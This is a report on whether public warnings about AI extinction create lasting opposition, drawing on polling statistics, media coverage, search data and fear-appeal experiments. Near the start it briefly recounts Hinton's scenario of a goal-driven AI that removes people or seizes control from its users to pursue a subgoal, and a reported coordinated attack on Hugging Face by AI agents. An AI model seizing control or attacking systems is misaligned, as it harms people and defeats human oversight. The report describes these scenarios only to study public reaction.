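# Fear campaigns against AI: whether scares and viral warnings produce a lasting public backlash

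## What counts as a scare, a backlash and a lasting change of opinion

When a famous scientist says that artificial intelligence (AI) may kill everyone, does the public turn against AI, and for how long? The answer matters to campaigners who want stricter rules and to companies that need customers and building permits. Among earlier technologies, nuclear power and genetically modified crops met opposition that outlasted the news stories behind it, while the alarm of the 1970s over gene-splicing in laboratories faded.

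Geoffrey Hinton, a British-Canadian computer scientist, is the best known of the scientists who have issued such warnings. He spent his career on neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units. In 1986 he co-wrote the paper that popularised backpropagation, the usual method of training them. Today's chatbots are built on such networks, which is why the press calls him the "Godfather of AI". He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. In May 2023 he left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI.

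An extinction warning is a public statement that AI could kill everyone or permanently end human control. Hinton's version does not require a malicious machine or user. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports Hinton's example of an AI whose task is to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system would conclude that getting rid of people is the best method. A more intelligent one would understand that its users wanted a better world to live in, but it might still take control from them, because control helps achieve almost any goal. The danger comes from subgoals, the intermediate aims that a system works out for itself while pursuing the goal it was given. In December 2024, Hinton put the probability of extinction within three decades at 10 to 20 per cent. Someone can accept that estimate and still expect humanity to survive,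 so belief in the warning is not straightforward to measure.

### Scares, fear appeals and backlash

A scare is a short period in which many people become alarmed about a technology after a warning, an accident or a news story. Many warnings produce no scare. The political scientist John Mueller (2018) points out that people are selective about which threats they fear. Americans took the threat of terrorism seriously, but warnings about genetically modified food did not alarm them.

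A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade by describing a threat to the audience. It usually warns people that something very bad will happen to them unless they do what it recommends, according to *Accepting Restrictions and Compliance With Recommended Preventive Behaviors for COVID-19*. Extinction warnings do not always fit that form. In May 2023, Hinton described the threat and then told a conference "I'm not sure there is a solution", according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune. By September 2026, according to Ma, he was also recommending that governments have independent evaluators test AI models.

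In this report, backlash means opposition strong and organised enough to deprive a technology of customers, permits, funding or legal freedom. Some political scientists use the word more narrowly, for movements that want to restore an earlier social order. A scare and a backlash can each occur without the other. Millions of people may be alarmed by a product but keep using it, and forty determined residents may stop a construction project that most of their neighbours have no opinion about.

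### Honest warnings and fearmongering

Critics of extinction warnings often call them fearmongering, meaning that they exaggerate or mislead. Whether a particular warning does so is usually disputed, and scholars of foreign policy, who have argued about this for longer than AI researchers, disagree on how to decide. In *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, Rosenberg (2025) distinguishes "threat inflation", which is knowingly exaggerating a threat to persuade people, from "threat emphasis", which is appealing to fear while sincerely believing the threat is massive. An outsider who does not know the speaker's intentions may struggle to tell the two apart. Thrall and Cramer, the editors of a volume on threat inflation in American politics, use the evidence as the standard and say that elites inflate a threat when they try to create concern beyond what "disinterested analysis would justify".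 By their definition, but not Rosenberg's, someone who sincerely but badly overestimates a threat can be guilty of inflating it.

The sincerity of a warning about AI is easier to judge than its accuracy. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, he warned of human extinction and wrote that it was "not a marketing stunt". Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, quotes Hubinger's statement and accepts that at least some people at these companies believe what they say, though he thinks they are wrong. He judges some of Coxon's claims true and others speculative, and complains that the media rarely distinguish between the two.

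It is harder to judge whether a scare is accurate. Aidan Gomez, who co-wrote the 2017 paper behind the design of current language models and now runs the AI company Cohere, called such talk "detached from the reality" in the 2023 report in Fortune. He was speaking about that year's models. Ma recounts how, by July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents had mounted a coordinated attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack was far less serious than extinction, but it weakens the argument that the danger is entirely imaginary.

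Other complaints are not about accuracy. Margaret Mitchell, formerly a leader of Google's AI ethics team, objected in 2023 that Hinton was skipping over discrimination and abuse that were already hurting people. The communication scholar Michael Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that an alarmist warning can also work as advertising, whether or not the speaker intends it, because a technology able to end civilisation must also be able to do routine office work. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, goes further and says the AI industry itself imposed the extinction story. All of these critics could be right and the warning could still be true. Nobody has yet observed a machine far more capable than people, and many of those who know the current systems best have a financial or career interest in them, so the disinterested analysis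 that Thrall and Cramer's test requires is scarce. It seems safer to treat "fearmongering" as a particular critic's accusation than as a description of a warning.

### Four levels of effect, and a test of "lasting"

A warning can affect attention, belief, salience and action. Attention is whether people notice the warning, as seen in news stories, searches and shares. Belief is what they think about the technology, such as whether it is dangerous. Salience is how high the issue ranks among the problems they care about, so a person can be sure that AI is dangerous and still vote based on food prices. Action covers protests, votes, purchases and laws.

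Research on health messages gives a reason to distinguish between these. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a systematic review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals were more effective at influencing early stages, such as processing information and forming attitudes, than intentions or actual vaccination. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and it found no difference in tetanus vaccine uptake between people who saw a flipchart with a fear appeal and people who saw one without. One study is weak evidence, but vaccination ought to be a favourable case for fear appeals because frightened people can respond by getting vaccinated. People frightened by an extinction warning have no equally definite way to respond.

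At all four levels, a change counts as lasting if the measure is still clearly above its pre-warning level a year after the warning. Some effects of fear fade much sooner. Rosenberg cites research in which the rise in a president's approval after an external threat sometimes lasted only a week or two. The one-year cutoff is a convention, and six months or three years would change the result in some cases. With this cutoff, the effect of Hinton's departure from Google could be judged from May 2024, but the effect of Coxon's resignation cannot be judged until September 2027. The test measures only persistence. If opinion is worse a year after a warning, the cause may be the warning itself or something that happened in between, such as layoffs, a lawsuit or another warning.

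An invented example shows how one level can occur without the others. Suppose that in June a famous engineer warns that household robots will one day turn on their owners.

| Level | Measure | May, before the warning | July | The following June | Lasting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | News stories a week on robot danger | 20 | 900 | 20 | No |
| Belief | Adults who call household robots dangerous | 40% | 55% | 49% | Yes |
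| Salience | Adults who name robots as the country's top problem | 2% | 8% | 2% | No |
| Action | Towns that ban robots from pavements | 0 | 1 | 30 | Yes |

Going by the news count, the scare is over, but going by the belief figures, the public may have changed its mind. Belief fell six points from its July peak but still passes the test for a lasting change, because the test compares it with May. Most of the bans came after news coverage had fallen, which can happen when a small group stays organised while everyone else loses interest.

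### Comparing one poll with another

The evidence on belief and salience comes mostly from polls, and the first thing to check in a poll is how its respondents were recruited. For a probability sample, the pollster draws people at random from the population, by dialling random telephone numbers or writing to random addresses. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up, often for small rewards. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared three online surveys of each kind with reliable government statistics and found twice as much error in the opt-in samples over 28 variables, from voting to health and family life.

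Some of that error comes from what Pew Research Center calls bogus respondents, who rush through surveys to collect the reward. They distort measures of rare attitudes most, because a few per cent of careless answers can outnumber the sincere ones when the true figure is close to zero. The economist Max Roser (2026) recounts an example in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. In one opt-in poll, 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew put the question to a probability-based panel, the figure was 3 per cent. Measures of salience have the same problem, because only a small share of people name AI as the country's most serious problem. Corrections are unreliable. Pew Research Center tested three screening methods in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) and found that one, matching respondents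 to voter records, increased the error by removing genuine people. Langer Research (2026), summarising the published studies, concludes that statistical adjustment does not consistently help either.

Poll results also depend on how the question is asked. When pollsters offer a middle answer, many people take it, and fewer choose either side. Roser gives an example from 2026: 9 per cent of Americans told Pew that they were more excited than concerned about AI, with 37 per cent in the middle, while 34 per cent told Quinnipiac University that AI would do more good than harm. Reading those figures as a trend would suggest an enormous swing in enthusiasm within a few months, but the swing would be an artefact of the questions. Polls can show a change only if they put the same question, with the same answer options, to the same population. The wording sometimes changes even in a good series. In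 2021 Pew opened its question with a short definition and spoke of "artificial intelligence computer programs"; it later dropped both, kept the answers the same and reports the results as one trend. That is probably harmless, but any change measured from 2021 could partly reflect the new wording.

With two identical questions in hand, one can ask whether the difference between the answers is larger than luck would produce. If a share p₁ of n₁ people gave an answer in the first poll and a share p₂ of n₂ people gave it in the second, the standard error of the difference is

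√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

Each fraction is the sampling variance of one poll, and because the samples are independent, the variances add. Multiplying the square root of their sum by 1.96 gives the 95 per cent margin of error for the change. The political scientist Charles Franklin (2002) gives an example in *The ‘Margin of Error’ for Differences in Polls*. President George W. Bush's approval went from 36 per cent of 1,002 adults in January 2007 to 32 per cent of 1,000 in February. The four-point fall was larger than each poll's margin of 3.1 points but smaller than the 4.15-point margin for the difference, so it was not quite significant. When two polls have the same margin, the margin for the change between them is about 1.4 times as large.

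In the robot example, with 1,000 people in each poll, the move from 40 to 49 per cent has a standard error of 2.2 points and a margin of error of 4.3 points. The nine-point rise is well outside that margin, whereas a three-point rise could easily have been due to chance. The margin is larger for changes in the gap between two answers, such as "concerned" minus "excited". According to Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error*, when two polls each have a three-point margin, a change in one candidate's lead over another has a margin of about eight points.

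The formula covers only random sampling error. It leaves out the extra variability from weighting, which pollsters use to correct for some groups being harder to reach, and errors from question wording, people the survey could not reach, and people who were not candid. According to *Key things to know about election polls in the United States*, a Pew explainer reposted by Brewminate, the real margin is often about double the reported one. Doubling the margin in the robot example gives 8.7 points, only slightly less than the nine-point rise. The formula can also err in the other direction. Pew and Gallup question members of standing panels, so some of the same people may answer both times. Because people tend to repeat their answers, the formula can then overstate the sampling error of the change.

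At the 95 per cent level, about one in twenty comparisons between polls will show a significant change even when opinion has not changed. Pollsters now ask dozens of questions about AI, so after any well-publicised warning a few of the answers will shift by chance, and those are likely to make headlines. Pew Research Center advises checking whether other surveys find the same change, and trusting a series of polls that move in one direction more than any single pair, even if each step is within the margin of error.

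## How warnings from AI insiders become news, and how quickly attention falls

Of the four levels, attention reacts fastest to a warning and is the easiest to count. Extinction warnings about AI have twice become major news, in spring 2023 and in September 2026. The main speaker in 2026 was a researcher little known outside the industry, but his warning drew many times more views than similar ones from people senior to him.

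### Spring 2023

Less than four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter dated 22 March 2023. It called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). No major laboratory stopped. A week after the letter, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the dangers of AI for two decades, argued in Time magazine that a pause was too little and that the world should shut down AI development.

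On 1 May the New York Times reported Hinton's departure from Google. He told the newspaper that he used to think general AI was decades away but had since shortened his estimate (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Reporters can do more with a famous man who quits his job than with a petition, because he has a biography and can give interviews.

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, followed on 30 May with a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, and so did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement proposed no policy, so people who disagreed about policy could all sign it, and it was short enough to quote in full in any news story. Neither the letter nor the statement gave a probability.

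These events fell within ten weeks of one another, when coverage of AI was already growing. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles that mention AI from the most visited free English-language news sites, covering the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. They analysed more than 49,000 sentences using frame semantics, a method that sorts words by the situation they bring to mind. The word "threat", for instance, implies a danger and somebody exposed to it. After the launch, media attention rose tenfold, experts and political leaders became more prominent, and the articles associated AI more closely with danger. The six months after the launch include the pause letter and Hinton's departure, so the comparison cannot separate their effect from that of ChatGPT.

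### September 2026

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Pacific time, Jacob Coxon posted a seven-post thread on X. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a language model. His opening post announced his resignation and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A later post warned that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

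Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), replied to that post 83 minutes after it appeared. He gave his estimate of more than 10 per cent within a decade and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) lists nine researchers and executives, including Coxon, who spoke up within 72 hours. Anna Wang of Anthropic called the fear common among her peers. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said his day job had been to think about how to stop AI from killing everyone. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI had no figure for extinction but thought humanity would be "quite lucky" to avoid all the bad outcomes.

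By the following night, Coxon was on CNN with Anderson Cooper, and Hinton was telling BBC Newsnight that a 10 per cent chance of extinction was a reasonable estimate. Coxon's opening post had over 115 million views by that evening, according to *Scoop*, Mills's (2026) interview with him for Axios. Lichtenberg gives the figures for two earlier resignations over safety, by Jan Leike and Mrinank Sharma.

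| Post on X | Date | Views |
|---|---|---|
| Leike leaves OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Sharma leaves Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Coxon's opening post | 8 September 2026 | Over 115 million in about a day |
| Coxon's post about extinction | 8 September 2026 | 24.1 million by 10 September |
| Hubinger's reply | 8 September 2026 | 40.2 million by 10 September |

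X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so one person can account for several views. Lichtenberg at one point treats Coxon's 100 million views as 100 million accounts, which overstates the audience. The post about extinction had about a fifth as many views as the opening post, although many other people must have read it in Hubinger's reply, which quoted it.

### Why this warning spread

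People tend to believe a witness who loses something by speaking out. Coxon told Mills that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from inflating the company's value. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had accused OpenAI as well. The lost shares are good evidence that he was sincere, but much weaker evidence that he was right. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors; he feared what the pressure to race would lead to.

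Hubinger's reply put the risk at "more than 10 per cent". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the warning as "vastly more explosive" after his reply. The figure fits in a headline, and readers can compare it with risks they know. Axios likens it to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Inside a laboratory, the same figure can be shorthand for great uncertainty about something unprecedented, but headlines seldom have room for that context.

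The story also included a quarrel, which journalists could cover without judging whether the forecast was sound. Many people took Hubinger's reply for either a blunder or fear marketing, weeks before a stock market flotation that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published a plan to keep building. Some of Coxon's opponents attacked him personally. Marcus describes false claims about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic and a thread that cast him, without real evidence, as a Democratic operative. Some people who normally disagree were on the same side. Gilmour (2026), in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher’s Apocalyptic Warning That AI May ‘Kill Us All’ Sends Chills*, notes that Jon Favreau, a former speechwriter for Barack Obama,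 and Bill Ackman, an investor aligned with Donald Trump's movement, both responded with one word, "Concerning".

Outlets then drew on each other's stories. *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026), a short report, was out by 6.33 the next morning, New York time. The Associated Press, whose stories other outlets reprint, distributed its own account, *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026), which Fortune carried. *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* (Pearl, 2026) notes that Coxon had a Wikipedia article the day after he resigned. Wikipedia requires "significant coverage" in independent sources before a person qualifies for an article, and the article then makes the next reporter's work easier.

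None of this fully explains the difference between Coxon and his predecessors. Leike and Sharma were also insiders who resigned, Hinton was far more famous, and estimates of a 10 to 25 per cent chance of some kind of catastrophe had circulated for years. Lichtenberg attributes the difference mainly to timing. When Hinton left Google, AI was mostly a source of astonishment, but by September 2026 many Americans had turned against the data centres that run it. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had also signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development.

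Lichtenberg's other explanation is an availability cascade, a chain reaction in which repeating a claim makes it easier to recall, so more people believe it and repeat it. The term comes from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Whether a cascade starts may depend on something as trivial as which accounts share a post in its first hour. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so Coxon's enormous reach is not evidence that his claim is better founded than Sharma's. Both explanations are plausible, but Lichtenberg arrived at them after the event and from about five cases, too few to show whether a warning spread because the public was receptive or because of luck.

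### How alarming the coverage was

Within two weeks, commentators of different politics were complaining that the press coverage was alarmist. Bonilla (2026), in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, written for the conservative media monitor NewsBusters, accuses the networks of echoing "hysterical fears" to promote regulation that would suit the AI industry. Graham (2026), in *BROADCAST BIAS*, an opinion piece for Fox News, likens the coverage to what he regards as an earlier panic over global warming. The technology writer Karl Bode (2026), who shares little of their politics, blames the industry in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* for persuading reporters to repeat "doomsday gibberish". These critics chose their own examples, so their articles are poor evidence of how much coverage was alarmist.

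Content analysis, in which researchers classify a large sample of texts by fixed rules, is a better method. All the studies of this kind described here predate Coxon. The largest, according to Rutgers' *Samuel and Colleagues Examine the Rise of AI Phobia* (2025), used language-processing software, machine learning and large language models to find the dominant themes and sentiment in nearly 70,000 headlines about AI. The study's abstract starts from the view that public fear is out of proportion to what AI can do. It also relies on earlier research for the idea that frightening headlines shape public perception. That link is weak because counting frightening headlines doesn't measure their effect on readers.

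*An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024), from the University of Málaga, defines alarm more specifically, looking for headlines that present AI as a kind of alien that is autonomous, opaque and independent of human beings. It covers 1,682 headlines from ten European and American newspapers, published before and after the launch of ChatGPT. The researchers combined several features of the headlines into an "AI anxiety index" using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted mix of variables that captures as much of their variation as possible. Such an index can pick up a headline that makes AI sound beyond anyone's control even if it never mentions extinction.

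In the years between the two episodes, the press as a whole wrote more about AI's effects on jobs and energy than about extinction. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared the risks reported by outlets in different countries and of different political leanings, and found the most emphasis on socioeconomic and environmental risks. Left-leaning outlets concentrated on those, while right-leaning outlets gave most prominence to malicious use.

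### The issue-attention cycle

In 1972 the American economist Anthony Downs described the usual course of public attention to a problem as a five-stage "issue-attention cycle", with concern about pollution as his main example. In the pre-problem stage, specialists worry about the problem but the public does not. In the second stage, alarmed discovery, a dramatic event alerts the public, and people are confident that society can solve the problem quickly. In the third, they realise what a solution would require, including sacrifices by those who benefit from the present arrangement. In the fourth, interest gradually declines as some people lose heart, others find the subject too threatening to think about, and others get bored. In the post-problem stage, the issue gets little attention apart from occasional revivals, but average attention stays higher than before the discovery, and organisations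 founded during the excitement often survive.

The first AI episode fits these stages reasonably well. Until early 2023, talk of extinction mostly stayed among AI researchers and on a few internet forums. Alarmed discovery ran from the pause letter to the statement of 30 May, and the bills and summits that soon followed showed confidence in a solution. The stage in which people realise what they would have to give up is harder to date, but a pause would have delayed products that many of them were starting to enjoy. In its March 2026 account of the decline, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy said that people "moved on" and began using AI for work, for school and to plan children's birthday parties. It said that everyone had simply stopped talking about the end of the world. The British government's AI Safety Institute, founded in 2023 during the period of excitement, has survived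 under a new name.

The Coxon episode came six months later. Downs allowed for revivals of attention but thought they would be smaller than the original alarm. This one was much larger than anything before it, at least on X. Perhaps September 2026 began a second cycle, with new evidence and a less friendly public. Downs's theory can't be used to determine whether it did, because it gives no durations and no measure of where one stage ends and the next begins. Almost any rise and fall in attention can be made to fit the five stages afterwards, so the cycle is more useful for describing 2023 than for predicting 2027.

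### What people searched for

Searching for a subject takes some effort, so it is a stricter measure of interest than seeing a headline. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) examined search trends through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the international AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low throughout. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when they rose as newspapers reported that teenagers had killed themselves after confiding in chatbots. The best-known case was Adam Raine's. The paper argues that parents can easily imagine losing a child, but few people can connect an AI takeover with their own lives.

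This finding is important but has limits. Few people frightened by Hinton would have searched for "AI extinction". They may have searched for his name or asked whether AI was going to kill them. Google Trends, the usual source of such data, also reports searches relative to the highest point on the chart rather than as totals, so a tall spike in 2025 can make earlier changes look small. Nor does the timing establish why people searched for regulation in August 2025, since the reports about Raine also covered a lawsuit against OpenAI. Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to talk about harms close to daily life, and the search data suit their case. Even so, if the warnings of 2023 had caused a large and lasting increase in curiosity about extinction or regulation, these series should show some trace of it.

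Google search data for 2023 give little support to the worry, raised at the time by critics such as Margaret Mitchell, that talk of extinction would take attention away from harms AI was already doing. Searches for Meredith Whittaker, a critic of the technology industry, and for the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's present effects on society, were higher after the spring than in the months before it. Interest in copyright and AI ethics also grew, while interest in extinction fell back. In a statistical model of the same data, searches about extinction had a modest negative link with searches about copyright, a positive link with searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, and no clear link with most of the other topics. Something else may have driven several of these searches at once, so the model is weak evidence about causes.

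Searches can also change for reasons unrelated to a famous warning. In June 2025, searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" jumped within a day, stayed high for eight weeks and dropped just as suddenly at the start of August. The cause is unclear.

### How fast attention fades

The simplest model of fading attention is the formula for radioactive decay:

A(t) = A₀ × 2^(−t/h)

Here A₀ is the level of attention at its peak, A(t) is the level after a time t, and h is the half-life, the time attention takes to fall by half. The view counts of Coxon's opening post are enough for a rough estimate of h. The post had about 115 million views when Mills reported on it, some 23 hours after it appeared, and 169 million on 13 September, according to paddo. Both figures are running totals, while A(t) is a rate, such as views per hour. But if the rate halves every h hours, the number of views still to come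 halves every h hours as well. Suppose that the post had collected practically all its views by 13 September. The share still to come after 23 hours was then

(169 − 115) / 169 = 0.32

and setting 2^(−23/h) equal to 0.32 gives

h = 23 / log₂(1/0.32) = 23 / 1.64 ≈ 14 hours.

Nearly five days is about eight half-lives, after which only 0.4 per cent of the views would be still to come, so the assumption is consistent with the result. The 169 million figure may cover the whole thread, not just its first post. If so, the first post gained fewer views after the first day, and its half-life was even shorter. Two data points are too few to establish whether the decline followed this curve.

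Attention to a subject can also outlast attention to a single post, because new events and reports renew it. By this formula, the post would have been getting views at about a thousandth of its initial rate on 14 September. Yet ABC and NBC led their evening news that day with the dangers of AI, which Bonilla calls the "consensus top story". Two days earlier, Hindustan Times' *America’s great AI freakout has begun* (2026) had described the worry as reaching offices and dinner tables. On 16 September, Charles (2026), in *Senior Google DeepMind Safety Researcher Quits His Job*, reported the resignation of Bilal Chughtai, who also warned that AI could "kill us all". By 18 September, according to Graham, Trump was calling the fears a hoax, which gave the networks another dispute to cover.

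What happened next is less clear, because nobody appears to have published a continuous count of coverage or searches from September to December. Cawley (2026), in *Trump's super intelligence is rapidly catching up in the USA*, reported on 13 October that American searches for "AI" were falling while searches for "super intelligence" had tripled. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI, so part of the fall may reflect a change of vocabulary rather than fading interest. Searches for either term are also weak evidence of fear of extinction.

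The formula has another shortcoming, which is that it lets attention fall to zero. Downs expected it to settle somewhat above its old level. Adding a floor B allows for that:

A(t) = B + (A₀ − B) × 2^(−t/h)

The half-life h determines how quickly the excitement fades, but after a year only B matters. A scare that fades within days could therefore still pass the test for a lasting change in attention if it leaves a few more reporters permanently assigned to the subject.

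### Fading attention and fading belief

A fall in searches and news coverage does not necessarily mean that people have stopped worrying. People look up a subject when it is new to them or when something has happened, so someone who decided in May 2023 that AI was dangerous had no need to search for it again in June. Newspapers also drop a warning once it is no longer new, whether or not anyone has answered it.

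A burst of attention doesn't show that people believe a warning. Some of Coxon's 115 million views came from people who thought he was talking nonsense, and Lichtenberg points out that a cascade can make agreement look far more widespread than it is. To find out what people believe, researchers have to ask them. In various polls cited by Trippenbach and colleagues, about 60 per cent of respondents kept saying they were concerned about losing control of AI, over the same years in which hardly anyone searched for "AI extinction".

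## What a frightening message does to the person who hears it

Psychologists have run experiments on frightening messages since the early 1950s, mostly to learn how to persuade people to quit smoking, care for their teeth or get vaccinated. Far fewer experiments have been about AI. The older research provides a theory of why the same warning leads some people to act and others to avoid the subject, and an estimate of how persuasive such messages usually are.

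### Judging the threat, then the remedy

The communication scholar Kim Witte set out the best-known theory, the extended parallel process model, in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992). The model builds on the psychologist Howard Leventhal's distinction between controlling a danger and controlling one's fear of it. Witte's *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995) explains that the listener makes two judgements, one after the other.

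The listener first judges the threat's severity (how much harm it would do) and their own susceptibility (how likely it is to happen to them). If the threat seems trivial or irrelevant, they stop considering the message and it has no effect. Witte's example is radon, a natural radioactive gas that seeps into houses and causes lung cancer. In 1988 American health officials announced that 80 million households should test for it. The tests were cheap and the problem was fairly easy to fix, but hardly anyone responded, because people underestimated the danger and assumed their own homes had less radon than average.

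Someone who does feel threatened then judges efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action would reduce the threat and whether they can take it. If the message doesn't mention an action, people rely on experience and on what they already believe. When efficacy seems high, they control the danger. A sunbather worried about skin cancer, for example, puts on sunscreen. When efficacy seems low, they control the fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or deciding that the speaker is trying to manipulate them. Witte calls that last response reactance. In either case, the perceived threat determines how strongly people respond.

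The model also predicts that if a campaigner makes a warning more frightening without offering a better remedy, people will accept the message more readily until the threat outweighs their confidence in the remedy. Past this point, which Witte calls the critical point, they stop trying to deal with the danger and start managing their fear. A useless remedy brings them to this point at once, but they never reach it if the remedy is very good.

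"AI may kill us all" is as severe as a threat can be, and it includes the listener. But someone who regards it as science fiction will put the probability near zero and, like the householders with radon, do nothing. For people who believe the warning, the difficulty is efficacy. Sunscreen protects whoever wears it, but nobody can buy private protection against an AI beyond human control. A petition or a letter to a legislator helps only if many other people sign or write too and a government then acts. Hinton's remark in 2023 that he was not sure there was a solution can only have lowered efficacy further. The model therefore predicts that many of those who take the warning seriously will put it out of their minds.

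This prediction is easy to overuse. Some of the people who dismissed Coxon's thread as marketing may have been managing their fear, but others had considered the argument and thought it was wrong, and an outsider can't tell which were which. The model also doesn't fit political opposition well. Witte was writing for officials who want the public to take sensible precautions, and she classes angry protests by the neighbours of a nuclear reactor as reactance, a way of coping with fear. People studying backlash are looking for those protests. By her standard, a warning fails if listeners get angry and ignore its advice, but the same warning could still lead to a company losing its building permit.

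People who live near a hazard seem to want information about remedies, which they need according to the model. After the 1986 Chernobyl accident, European authorities tried to reassure the public that their own reactors were safe. Witte cites a poll taken near two French nuclear power stations, in which 11 per cent of people wanted information about the risk of an accident and 40 per cent wanted information about measures to protect the public if one happened.

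### How well fear appeals work

Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, carried out the largest meta-analysis of fear appeals up to that time. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate. This one covers 127 articles with 248 separate samples and 27,372 participants. In each experiment, one group received a frightening message and another received a milder message or none. The researchers then compared the groups' attitudes, intentions and behaviour, and expressed the difference as a standardised effect size:

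d = (average of the frightened group − average of the comparison group) / standard deviation

The statistic d divides the effect of the message by the standard deviation, which measures how much people within a group differ. The average d was 0.29, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.35. If the answers follow a bell curve, about 61 per cent of the people who saw the frightening message were closer to its position than the average person in the comparison group, compared with 50 per cent if the message had no effect. The message persuades some people, but most would have given much the same answer without it.

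The table translates several of the averages in the same way.

| Type of fear appeal | Samples | d | Share above the comparison group's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 248 | 0.29 | 61% |
| Says that the remedy works or is easy | 92 | 0.43 | 67% |
| Does not say so | 154 | 0.21 | 58% |
| Recommends a single action | 82 | 0.43 | 67% |
| Recommends a repeated action | 166 | 0.21 | 58% |
| Stresses severity and personal risk | 78 | 0.39 | 65% |
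| Stresses severity only | 125 | 0.23 | 59% |

Messages with a statement about efficacy worked about twice as well as those without one, as Witte would expect. But messages without one still moved people slightly in the intended direction, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no condition in which fear appeals backfired. They didn't find a critical point either. In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison between very and moderately frightening messages, the difference was −0.05, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.24. Extra fear seemed to add nothing, although the interval is wide enough to include some harm or some benefit.

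The finding on efficacy comes mostly from comparing separate experiments, which may also have differed in other ways. A few researchers varied efficacy within a single experiment, with mixed results. In Chu's 1966 experiment, the effect on behaviour rose from 0.36 with low efficacy to 1.71 with high efficacy. In a 2009 experiment by Ordoñana and colleagues, the effect was 0.59 without an efficacy message and 0.52 with one.

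*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a debate that has lasted since the 1960s, in which opponents of fear appeals argue that frightening messages trigger defensive reactions and work only in very rare cases. An earlier meta-analysis by Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) found negative effects for some outcomes.

These experiments differ greatly from warnings about AI. Of the samples, 202 concerned health and 145 consisted of university students. Only 13 dealt with the environment or society, and their average effect of 0.24 is very uncertain. The results are not encouraging for extinction warnings, which emphasise severity and seldom offer a remedy, because messages that stressed severity alone had no clear effect on behaviour. The messages' greater effect on single actions also matters, since a frightened person might sign one petition, but opposing an industry takes years.

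### Three studies of warnings about AI

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of extinction makes people care less about the harm AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments from the first half of 2024 with 10,800 participants, all in the United States except 1,500 in Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about catastrophic risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing consistent across topics.

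The extinction headlines made people somewhat more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rose by 0.28 in the February 2024 experiment and by 0.25 in the June one, as if about one person in four had moved up a single step. In June, Hoes and Gilardi also used a scale from 1 to 10, on which the average rose by 0.31. That is a smaller share of the scale, and the rise was no longer statistically significant once they corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

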